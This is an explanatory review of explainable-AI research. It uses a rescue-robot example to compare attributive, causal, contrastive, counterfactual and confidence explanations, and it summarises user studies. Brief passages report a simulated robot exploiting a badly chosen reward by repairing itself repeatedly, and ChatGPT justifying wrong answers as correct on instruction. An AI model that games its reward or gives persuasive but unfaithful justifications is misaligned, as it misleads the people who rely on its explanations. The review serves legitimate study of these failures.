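# Which types of explanation help people who work with AI systems

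## What an explanation tells a user, and the five types on one example

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of how to make AI systems' outputs understandable to people. It began with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied hand-written rules and could list the ones behind a conclusion. Interest revived in the 2010s, when machine learning produced systems whose inner workings nobody can read directly, and hospitals, banks and courts began to use them.

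In this field, an explanation answers a question about something an AI system did or advised. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another and defines an explanation as the answer to a why-question. People tend to ask why when an event surprises them. Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider, who held that people ask because they want a stable picture of someone or something, so that they can predict and control what happens next.

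An explanation's type depends on its content, not its wording, length or medium. A bar chart and a sentence can carry the same content. Authors easily confuse type with presentation, and *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020), a formal catalogue of explanation types for system designers, criticizes an earlier taxonomy for doing so. Five types matter most for people who work with AI systems. An explanation can tell them which inputs mattered (attributive), what led to the action (causal), why the AI chose one option over another (contrastive), what would have changed the decision (counterfactual), or how likely the decision is to be right (confidence).

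### A rescue robot proposes a room

Take an invented case. A firefighter searches a burning building with a robot that measures each room and proposes which one to search first. It scores rooms by a fixed formula:

score = 10 × heat signal − 5 × smoke − 0.2 × distance in metres

The heat signal shows how strongly the sensors pick up what may be body heat. Two rooms are in question.

| Room | Heat signal | Smoke | Distance | Score |
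|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.8 (+8) | 0.4 (−2) | 10 m (−2) | 4 |
| North | 0.5 (+5) | 0.1 (−0.5) | 5 m (−1) | 3.5 |

The robot proposes searching the east room first and estimates a 70% chance that this is the right choice. That estimate is separate from the formula, which only ranks the rooms.

The firefighter could use an explanation most simply to decide whether to accept the robot's proposal. If she knows that a boiler stands in the east room and learns that the robot based its proposal mainly on the heat signal, she has grounds to reject it. She might also correct the robot by telling it to ignore heat from that corner, so that its next proposal is better. Over several rooms, she may learn to predict its proposals and plan her own route without waiting for them. She can also divide the work, so that the robot goes into the smoke in the east while she takes the north room.

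An explanation is actionable when it helps the user make a better choice. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) start from this idea in their survey, *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, and say that the person who receives an explanation should ask what she will do with it. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) add in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* that explanations help a person working in a team with machines judge when to take control and what kind of control to use.

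### How researchers measure whether an explanation helped

Decision accuracy is the most direct measure of whether an explanation helps. Researchers give one group the AI's advice with an explanation and another group the advice alone, then compare how many cases each group gets right. Both groups need the advice because good advice raises accuracy by itself, and an experiment that compared explained advice with no advice couldn't separate the two effects. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) used a stricter baseline, showing the comparison group both the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so an explanation had to improve on the two together.

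When a person and an AI both act, as in a search, researchers can score the pair on measures such as people found, minutes used or points in a game. A stricter test is whether the pair does better than the AI would have done alone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) applied this test to individuals by counting the participants who were more accurate than the AI advising them.

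Two people can make equally accurate decisions with an AI while relying on it differently. Suppose the robot makes 100 proposals, each a choice between two rooms, and 70 are right. A firefighter who follows every proposal makes 70 right decisions. A colleague who follows 60 of the 70 right proposals and rejects 10 of the 30 wrong ones also makes 70 right decisions. The firefighter shows more overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong, because she follows 30 wrong proposals and her colleague follows 20. But her colleague's caution also leads him to reject 10 right proposals. Appropriate reliance requires both following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong, so researchers separately report how often people follow right and wrong advice.

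Even these two rates don't account for the possibility that the firefighter may have already chosen east before the robot proposed it, in which case agreement doesn't show reliance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) therefore records each participant's choice before showing the AI's advice, then examines the cases where the two disagree. It measures how many of the people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's right answer, and how many of those who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

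Researchers test prediction by showing people a new case and asking what the AI will do with it. They usually measure workload, the mental effort a task demands, with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task on six scales such as mental demand and time pressure. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used it in an egg-cooking task, along with a trust questionnaire and a count of how many participants achieved a perfect egg within five trials. Measuring workload alongside performance is sensible because an explanation that improves decisions slightly but doubles the effort may not be worth using in an emergency such as a building fire.

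Ratings of satisfaction and trust are the easiest data to collect. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used, has eight items, including "This explanation of how the machine learner works has sufficient detail". Trust is harder to define. Some researchers treat it as an attitude and ask users about it; others infer it from how often users follow the AI, as *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes. These two measures can disagree, since a user who distrusts a system may still follow it for lack of time. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) observes that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance, and that researchers still have no agreed framework for evaluation.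 Two papers that both report that explanations "worked" can therefore mean quite different things by it.

### Liking an explanation and deciding better with it

Users' ratings and the quality of their decisions need to be measured separately. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) measured impressions and performance in the same experiment. Its 200 participants saw 20 short restaurant reviews that a simple program had labelled positive or negative, then predicted the program's labels for new sentences. Some participants saw only the labels. Others also saw a heatmap or bar chart of how much each word had counted towards the label, and some could test the program on their own sentences. Afterwards, everyone rated how predictable the program was.

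Ratings were higher with heatmaps than with bar charts, but the form of explanation had no detectable effect on how well people predicted the labels. The researchers added random noise to the program for two further groups, who saw no explanations. Predictions got worse, but ratings did not fall. People who trusted the program more were also worse at predicting it.

With 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Explanations can mislead because they are unfaithful, meaning that the reasons they give don't match what produced the output. Here the word scores were the program's actual decision rule, so unfaithfulness can't account for the lack of a measured benefit. People's ratings of how well they could predict the program had almost no simple correlation with their correct predictions (0.05), but in a model that also accounted for trust, time spent and other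 factors, people who felt able to predict the program did so somewhat better.

Professionals show a similar gap. Van der Waa and colleagues had health care professionals work with an AI agent in a simulated pandemic, assigning patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or home treatment when there were too few resources for everyone. The professionals made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, but when asked afterwards, they called them useful. Time pressure or too much trust in the agent may account for this, but the study was exploratory and could not establish the cause. Clarity ratings are not a reliable guide to whether explanations help, either. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants rated a display of the AI's probabilities clearer than its explanations, yet neither detectably improved accuracy beyond what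 the AI's prediction alone achieved.

People can also underrate an explanation that helps them. Schuff and colleagues cite a study by Deslauriers and others in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less, apparently because they mistook effort for failure. For the same reason, readers might give poor ratings to an explanation that makes them think.

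### The five types applied to the robot's choice

Each sentence in this table explains the same proposal, to search east first.

| Type | Question it answers | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attributive | Which inputs counted, and how much? | East scores 4: the heat signal added 8 points, smoke took off 2 and distance took off 2. |
| Causal | What led to the proposal? | The sensors picked up a strong heat signal in east, which gave east the highest score, and the robot's rule is to propose the highest-scoring room. |
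| Contrastive | Why east and not north? | East has the stronger heat signal (0.8 against 0.5), and this outweighs its thicker smoke and greater distance. |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the proposal? | If the smoke reading in east had been above 0.5 instead of 0.4, the robot would have proposed north. |
| Confidence | How likely is the proposal to be right? | The robot is 70% sure that east is the right room to search first. |

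All five sentences are true, but they are not interchangeable. The firefighter cannot tell from the attributive sentence that the choice was close, because it leaves out the north room. The counterfactual sentence shows her that a rise of 0.1 in one smoke reading would make the two rooms tie. The contrastive sentence directs her to the heat signal, which is what she needs if she knows about the boiler. Only the confidence sentence gives the chance that the proposal is right, which matters because a robot can apply its formula correctly and still propose an empty room.

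### Where the types come from, and why authors divide them differently

The five types draw on several catalogues. Chari and colleagues reviewed the literature and distinguished nine types, each with an example question. Their list includes contrastive and counterfactual explanations as separate types. The closest type to a causal explanation is "trace-based", which sets out the steps the system took to reach its recommendation. The list has no separate type for attributive or confidence explanations. A "statistical" explanation comes close to confidence, but its example question is about the percentage of patients with a condition who recovered, not the chance that this recommendation is right.

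The other five entries (case-based, contextual, everyday, scientific and simulation-based) mostly use material from outside the decision, such as earlier cases, published studies or background on the situation. When Chari and colleagues studied how clinicians would use a prototype system for diabetes care, everyday and contextual explanations made up more than half of what the clinicians needed. A user may therefore want an explanation that none of the five types in the table provides.

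The word "attributive" comes from Čyras and colleagues, who sort explanations into attributive, contrastive and actionable ones. Their attributive type includes the chain of rules behind a conclusion as well as the weight of each input, so it would also cover the causal sentence about the robot. They reserve "actionable" for explanations that show how to change the system or the problem to get a desired outcome, but the word can equally describe any explanation that helps a user choose. Van der Waa and colleagues treat confidence as a separate type, alongside feature attribution and contrast. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) note in *Questioning the AI* that an older list of user questions, by Lim and Dey, already included certainty.

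The "causal" type is harder to define, because on Miller's account nearly every explanation involves causes. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) finds that AI researchers usually contrast causal explanations with counterfactual ones, while psychologists more often distinguish explanations that cite a chain of events from those that cite a goal. A causal explanation, as the table uses the term, can cite either, so "the sensors picked up heat" and "the robot is trying to find survivors" both qualify.

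The terms most easily confused are "contrastive" and "counterfactual", because both involve something that did not happen. For Miller, a contrastive question involves a different outcome, which he calls the foil, following the philosopher Peter Lipton. For example, north is the foil to east. A counterfactual involves a different cause, such as thicker smoke. So a contrastive explanation compares two options using the same readings, while a counterfactual explanation changes a reading and traces what happens as a result.

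Many authors do not keep to this distinction between contrastive and counterfactual explanations. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that people sometimes call counterfactual explanations contrastive. Čyras and colleagues classify counterfactuals as a type of contrastive explanation. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, use "contrastive" for statements about how the data would have had to differ to produce a different result. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) argues that the terms are not synonymous, although authors often use them interchangeably.

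Merging the two makes some sense, since a counterfactual that ends in north is a kind of answer to "why not north?". But it can be an odd one. A firefighter who asks why the robot prefers east wants the reasons for going east, and "because the smoke there is not thick enough to change the result" does not give her any. From here on, "contrastive" means a comparison with a foil, and "counterfactual" means a change in the conditions that would have changed the decision. By these definitions, the explanations that Mittelstadt and colleagues call contrastive are counterfactual, like the sentence about thicker smoke, and evidence about them belongs with that type.

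## Attributive explanations: which inputs counted

An attributive explanation divides a score among its inputs. This is easy for the east room because the robot's formula is a plain sum, so each term is one input's share. Most machine-learning models are not sums, and the effect of one input can depend on the others, so their scores can't be divided this way. Researchers often use the Shapley value instead, a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing gains among players who cooperate in a game.

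### How the Shapley value divides a score

The calculation starts from a baseline, a reference case such as an average room. The inputs switch one at a time from their baseline values to their real ones, and each switch changes the score. Because the size of a change can depend on which inputs have already switched, the calculation covers every possible order. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes across all of them. In symbols:

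φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The score when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have baseline values is v(S), so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the score when i joins S. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs there are six orders, and each input comes first in two of them, so the change it makes on its own has a weight of 1/3.

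For a formula that is a plain sum, every order gives the same answer, and the calculation shrinks to:

share of an input = weight × (value − average value)

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives this result for linear models whose inputs vary independently. Suppose the average room in the building has a heat signal of 0.5, a smoke reading of 0.2 and a distance of 15 metres. Its score is 5 − 1 − 3 = 1.

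| Input | Weight | East | Average room | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat signal | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 × 0.3 = +3 |
| Smoke | −5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −5 × 0.2 = −1 |
| Distance | −0.2 | 10 m | 15 m | −0.2 × (−5) = +1 |

The shares add up to 3, which takes the score from the average room's 1 to east's 4.

The order in which inputs are switched matters when they interact. Suppose a different robot uses the same formula but adds a bonus of 2 points to any room with a heat signal above 0.7 and a distance under 12 metres. East qualifies and the average room does not. If heat switches first, it adds 3 points, and distance then adds 1 point plus the bonus. If distance switches first, it adds 1 point, and heat then adds 3 points plus the bonus. Averaged over both orders, heat gets 4 points and distance gets 2, so they split the bonus equally.

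Lundberg and Lee apply this rule to machine-learning models in their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They proved that only Shapley values divide a model's output into additive shares that meet three requirements. The shares sum to the output, and an input that is missing from the case gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall. LIME, an earlier method that fits a simple linear model around a single case, can violate the first or third requirement with its usual settings.

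The computation needed for exact shares grows quickly because each extra input doubles the number of sets, and twenty inputs give more than a million. SHAP software therefore often estimates the shares from a sample of sets, although faster exact methods exist for some kinds of model, such as decision trees.

### The result depends on the baseline

The shares in the table differ from the terms in the robot's formula: distance adds 1 point in the table but subtracts 2 in the formula. The formula's terms are also shares, measured from a baseline of zero for every reading. Both sets are correct, and so is a third set whose baseline comes from a building where the fire has spread and the average heat signal is 0.9.

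| Baseline | Starting score | Heat | Smoke | Distance | East's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings zero | 0 | +8 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Average room | 1 | +3 | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| Average room, hotter building | 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 4 |

A firefighter who sees "distance: −2" might think east is far away, when it is closer than the average room. In the hotter building, even the heat signal counts against east, although the reading is still 0.8.

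Lundberg and Lee's proof does not remove this problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the solution is unique only after someone has fixed the rule for scoring a case with some inputs missing (v in the formula). SHAP software fills in the missing inputs from background data, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that different background data can produce different explanations of the same output from the same model. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to neural networks that model physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. The robot could do this by adding "compared with an average room in this building".

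The designer must also decide how to handle inputs that vary together. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in missing inputs. The "marginal" version draws them from the data without regard to the known inputs. This stays closer to how the model works, but it can create cases that never occur, such as a blazing room with no smoke. The "conditional" version draws only values that fit the known inputs, which stays closer to how the world works. But if hot rooms are usually smoky, a high heat signal also raises the expected smoke, so heat gets part of the deduction that the robot's formula makes for smoke.

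### What the firefighter can do with the shares

Attributions are most useful for checking whether a decisive input is wrong or irrelevant. The boiler in the east room matters because it distorts the input with the largest share. If it distorted an input with a share near zero, the firefighter would have less reason to worry. And if a large share went to something that should not matter, such as the room's number, she could doubt the robot's proposals in general.

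She might also want to subtract heat's 3 points to find what east would score with an average heat signal. This works for the robot's actual formula, where east would score 1, but not for the robot with the bonus. There heat's share is 4 points, but an average heat signal would lower the score by 5, because east would also lose the whole bonus. So an attribution does not, in general, show how much the score would change if an input changed. Nor does it show what would flip the decision, which also depends on north's score, and that is not part of east's attribution. A contrastive explanation compares the two rooms directly.

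The shares also don't show whether the robot is right, because even a perfectly faithful attribution can look the same for a wrong proposal as for a right one.

### People read more into importance than it contains

Many people overlook such limits. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small et al., 2024) tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants read about a model that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease. Half worked with a logistic regression and half with a decision tree, both simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that the explanations were faithful.

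Each participant saw four explanations, each about a different disease and person: a bar chart of feature importance, a plot of how the prediction changed with two inputs, a counterfactual sentence, and the model itself. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement concerned explicated information, which the explanation contained. The other concerned unspecified information, which the explanation did not give, so "impossible to infer" was always the right answer.

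The bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model overall. Participants could tell from it that glucose mattered most, but not whether raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because a measurement that strongly lowers the risk can have as long a bar as one that raises it.

With the bar chart, 68% judged the explicated statement correctly, compared with 85% for the plot, 53% for the counterfactual sentence and 50% for the model itself. The unspecified statements were harder: even with the counterfactual sentence, only 39% recognised that they could not infer an answer, and participants did significantly worse with the bar chart. Those who drew an unsupported conclusion from the chart were more confident than those who recognised its limits. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was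 the right answer for four.

The experiment is a weak basis for ranking the types of explanation because the statements and formats differed between them. The mistake about direction would also be less likely with the robot's shares, which have plus and minus signs. But people can still misread signed shares by drawing conclusions about a whole model from an explanation of a single decision. Xuan and colleagues cite work by Chromik and others in which users drew such conclusions. The robot deducts points for distance, and east gets "distance: +1" only because it is nearer than average. The firefighter would make this mistake if she took the +1 to mean that distance raises a room's score.

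### Whether attributions improve decisions

For text, an attribution often takes the form of a saliency map, which highlights the words that counted most. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested such maps on 136 people in a question-answering task. Participants read a short passage, a question and an AI's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong. One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the map highlighted nearby words such as "posthumously declared". The right answer, Khagan, appeared earlier in the passage. Readers could see roughly where the AI's answer came from, but the highlighting made it look as well supported as a correct one.

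People judged 95 of 120 answers correctly with no explanation, 97 of 120 with highlights from integrated gradients (a common way to compute saliency), and 87 of 120 with highlights from a newer method. They judged 92 of 128 correctly with highlights made by other people, and 86 of 120 when only the AI's answer was highlighted.

Other groups saw written explanations and answered slightly harder questions. On these questions, people without explanations got 87 of 120 right. Explanations by other people raised this to 92, while explanations by ChatGPT and sentences taken from the passage each lowered it to 81. The ChatGPT explanations were not attributions, since a different model had produced the answers, and the researchers had told ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct even when it was wrong.

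The groups without explanations did better than several of the groups with them, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.28 for the highlights and 0.33 for the texts). With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Whether the AI's answer was correct had a much clearer effect. Across all groups, participants accepted 95% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones.

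Ratings again did not match performance. Participants rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those from integrated gradients, yet the integrated-gradients group made the most correct judgements. Pafla and colleagues speculate that the less helpful highlights made people check the passage more carefully. They also suspect that people approve of highlights that mark the words they would have marked themselves. People who trusted the AI less judged its answers more accurately, though this may be partly because half the answers in the study were wrong, which favoured distrust.

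An AI can explain a decision about an image by highlighting parts of it or by showing similar images from its training data. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested both approaches on 274 people who identified birds in 12 photographs. Participants answered alone, then saw the advice of an AI that was right about seven of the birds, and could change their answer. One group saw only the advice. The other groups also saw either SHAP highlights, the two most similar training images, or those images with highlights on them.

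| Group | Right at first | Right at the end | Switched to right advice when wrong at first | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| SHAP highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar images | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Similar images with highlights | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

SHAP highlights gave no measurable benefit over advice alone. The two groups that saw similar images were more likely than the SHAP group to switch to the AI's answer when it was correct, but less likely than the advice-only group to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. Similar images seem to have made people follow the AI more in general, and final accuracy was about the same.

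In a second task, participants had to guess the AI's answer for four new photographs from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both training images matched its answer, people who saw those images guessed its answer about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw only highlights. This makes sense, because a highlight on a wing shows where the AI found its evidence but not which species that evidence suggested. But knowing the AI's answer did not protect people from its mistakes. Casolin and colleagues tested only one method of each kind, so other ways of highlighting or choosing examples might work differently.

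Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether a better choice of baseline helps, using their eight versions of the Shapley value. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases such as loan applications and card payments. Participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest shares and short statements such as "Age value of 70 is high", then decided whether the case was risky.

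None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy over no explanation, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out modest effects. Accuracy depended far more on how wrong the model's score was than on which version people saw. Three versions, including the conditional one and one with an average baseline, raised the odds of people reporting higher confidence in their decisions by about 50 to 60%. The zero baseline made people more likely to call the explanation confusing.

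### Attributions for language models

With a language model, the designer must first decide what counts as an input. A single word is often too small a unit to explain an answer, and a score for a whole paragraph doesn't show which part of it mattered. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users group the words themselves. The tool removes groups of words from the text, measures how the model's answers change, and estimates a Shapley value for each group.

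In their worked example, GPT-4o mini correctly advised against a restaurant for a customer who disliked raw meat. A developer wanted to know whether the model had reached this answer for the right reason, which is the same kind of check as the firefighter's question about the boiler. Shares for whole sentences pointed to the relevant part of the text but were too coarse to answer the question. After the developer separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", the shares showed that the model had relied on the restaurant serving only steak tartare.

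Boyle and colleagues tested the tool with ten people. The four without machine-learning experience rated it 3.0 out of 7 for ease of use but 6.3 for helping them understand the model. Four experts then compared participants' explanations with those from two automatic methods, and preferred the participants' explanations 64% of the time. Neither part of the study measured whether the explanations helped anyone catch a wrong answer.

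In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), which also relied on ratings, survey participants mostly found attributions for programming tasks faithful and useful. But people cannot see what a model used, so their ratings of faithfulness mainly show that the highlighted parts looked plausible. This matters because highlights for language models can miss the evidence altogether. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which a model copied the correct answer from a text, but none of the five most highlighted words or word fragments matched it. Some highlights fell on punctuation or on the wording of the question, so a user who checked only the highlighted words would have missed the evidence.

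## Causal explanations: what led to the action

Unlike an attribution, a causal explanation can show the firefighter what the robot is trying to do or what rule it follows. This matters most for systems that act over time, because one move may only make sense as preparation for another. The term "causal explanation" covers three kinds of content.

| Content | Explanation of the proposal to search east first |
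|---|---|
| Events and rules | The sensors measured a heat signal of 0.8 in east, so east scored 4 and north 3.5, and the robot's rule is to propose the room with the highest score. |
| Beliefs and goals | The robot has the goal of finding people, and its map marks the heat in east as a possible person. |
| Purpose | Searching east first should get the robot to a survivor sooner. |

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* calls explanations by events and rules "mechanistic" and groups goals and purposes together as "teleological". Goals and purposes are worth separating because a designer can program a robot to store goals and beliefs, which software can then look up. The robot in the running example stores neither goals nor beliefs. It has a formula, and the purpose of finding survivors belongs to the people who wrote it. If the heat in east comes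 from the boiler, the firefighter needs to be told about the heat to spot the mistake. An explanation by purpose alone would not help her, because the purpose is still to reach a survivor sooner.

### Looking up goals and beliefs in the program

Some designers build robots as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that store facts about the world (beliefs), goals (desires) and the plans they have adopted (intentions). In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) describes how to explain such an agent's actions using a tree in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it.

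Suppose the rescue robot can find people by searching east, north or in the cellar, and each plan requires a clear route. To explain why the robot went east, the software moves up the tree from that action and collects the goals the action served. It then collects the conditions that made the plan possible and those that ruled out other plans. If another plan was also possible, the explanation includes the robot's preference for the plan it chose. The explanation might be that the robot had the goal of searching east, the corridor was clear, debris blocked the cellar stairs, and the robot preferred east to north.

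Such lists soon get long. In Winikoff's example, an office agent picks up its own staff card on the way to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six items, including that a colleague was not in her office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When Winikoff tested explanations on people, giving one had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.

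A short list of causes may be more useful than a long one. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people to rate explanations from a kitchen robot. In one scene, a user asks the robot to load cups into the dishwasher, but it leaves the cups on the table and opens the dishwasher first. The user needs to know that the robot cannot open the door while holding anything. On a five-point scale of usefulness, explanations that gave only the key facts behind an action averaged 4.38, compared with 3.88 for long lists of beliefs, 3.34 for long lists of intentions and 1.59 for the overall goal alone.

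Participants were also more likely to want an explanation when an action surprised them, with each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale roughly tripling the odds. Wang and colleagues therefore propose that the robot keep a list of the actions a user expects to follow each one it takes, and explain itself only when its next action is not on the list.

### Following a causal graph to the reward

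Many agents have no stored goals to look up. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and often produces a neural network that turns situations into actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains such agents with a causal graph. Its nodes are quantities in the agent's world, and its arrows show which quantities affect which others when the agent takes a given action. The researchers drew the arrows by hand, and software estimated the strength of each effect from the agent's experience during training.

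To explain an action, the software follows the arrows from that action to whatever brings reward. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, building a supply depot allows a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. When a chain is long, the method keeps only the first and last links. If the rescue robot clears debris to open a corridor, enters east and locates a person, which enables a rescue, the explanation would mention the open corridor, the located person and the rescue. It would leave out that the robot entered east, which the firefighter can probably infer. In a longer chain, though, the missing steps may be the ones she needs.

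A mistake in the graph carries over into the explanations. If the designer forgot that opening a door can feed a fire, more training data won't add the missing arrow, because the software only estimates effects that the designer drew.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) builds the graph from the agent's own calculation instead. The method suits planners, which are programs that choose actions by computing expected reward. The software varies parts of the calculation, such as the robot's location or the reward for reaching a goal, and checks whether the chosen action changes. It then gives each part a responsibility score.

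In one example, a simulated robot turns left, and the time remaining before it breaks down has the highest score, 0.85. Had the robot gone straight to its goal, it would have broken down on the way. In another, the robot earns a small reward for each repair, so it repairs itself over and over. The analysis shows that the reward at one of the main goals has no influence on the robot's action, because the robot will never go there. An engineer could use this result to find and correct the badly chosen reward. But an exact analysis has to check combinations of variables, and their number grows so fast that large problems require approximations.

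A third way is to learn the arrows from recordings, as *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) does. Experts first choose the quantities, such as the number of units of each type in the strategy game MicroRTS. For each pair, a statistical model makes many estimates of how one quantity affects the change in the other, accounting for the rest. The software draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. The model also includes elapsed time, because two quantities can seem linked just because both grow as a game goes on.

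Zhang and colleagues stress that the graph describes the agent's behavior, not its internal computations. In a small version of MicroRTS, a model based on the graph predicted 86.0% of the agent's actions, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree.

### Simulating what else could have happened

A fixed graph works poorly in traffic, where the vehicles that affect one another change from moment to moment. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the graph with a simulator. Its method, CEMA, rewinds the record to before the action, simulates many ways events could have continued, and looks for what best distinguishes the runs with the action from those without it.

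Suppose the software rewinds the rescue robot's record by one minute and simulates that minute 100 times, with the fire spreading a little differently each time.

| Condition in east | Runs | Runs in which the robot proposed east |
|---|---|---|
| Strong heat | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Weak heat | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Thin smoke | 50 | 27 (54%) |
| Thick smoke | 50 | 23 (46%) |

Heat makes a difference of 80 percentage points and smoke only 8, so the explanation is heat. To handle many factors together, CEMA fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts the action from the factors, and ranks the factors by their weights. The method is based on a theory by Quillien and Lucas that people choose causes by imagining variations on what happened and noticing which factor correlates with the outcome.

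To find an action's purpose, CEMA rewinds to just before the action and compares the results of runs that include it with those of runs that don't. If the robot reaches a survivor in three minutes on average when it searches east first, and in five when it doesn't, the explanation is that searching east first saves time.

Gyevnar and colleagues applied CEMA to a self-driving car in four traffic scenes. In one, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right. When a passenger asks why the car will change lanes, CEMA's answer is that the car will reach its goal sooner. If the passenger asks why, the next answer is that the other vehicle will be slower, and the one after that is that the vehicle will slow down and turn right. Each answer is short, and the passenger decides how far back to trace the causes. CEMA identified the same main causes as experts had, even when the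 researchers increased the number of vehicles in this scene to 20.

The researchers wrote the questions in code by hand, so CEMA did not have to interpret ordinary speech. CEMA also depends on its simulator. If the rescue simulator contains people but no boilers, strong heat will indicate a survivor in every run, and the predicted two-minute saving will be wrong in this building.

### A language model that questions the simulator

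*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a method in which a language model chooses what to simulate. The model receives the user's question and a record of events. It can then use the simulator to add or remove an agent, make an agent act differently, or report what an agent was doing at a given time. The model drafts an explanation after each result and writes a final one after at most ten rounds. For the rescue robot, it might first test what happens when the robot searches north, then remove the heat source in the east and check whether the robot still goes there.

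The simulator is meant to stop the model from inventing a plausible explanation. In the lane-change scene, GPT-4.1 without a simulator wrote that the other vehicle had moved ahead and made room for the car to change lanes. In fact, the other vehicle was in the way. With the simulator, the same model wrote that the car changed lanes to avoid slowing down.

AXIS did worse when other drivers behaved irrationally, apparently because the language models never tested the possibility that someone was breaking the rules. The models also had trouble with vehicles hidden from view. One model, Llama 3.3, removed a vehicle it had not examined before and based its next explanation on the result of that test alone. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so current ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

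People can also invent a plausible story about an agent without a language model's help. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) warns that goals attributed to an agent after watching it only a few times are unreliable and need checking over many interactions. For example, if the robot enters one hot room and finds a person, the firefighter may conclude that it can recognise people, when it only measures heat.

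### What people gained from causal explanations

The best evidence that causal explanations improve understanding comes from Madumal and colleagues. They divided 120 people into four groups, who watched clips of an agent playing StarCraft II and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so a person who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

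| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detail | 10.20 |

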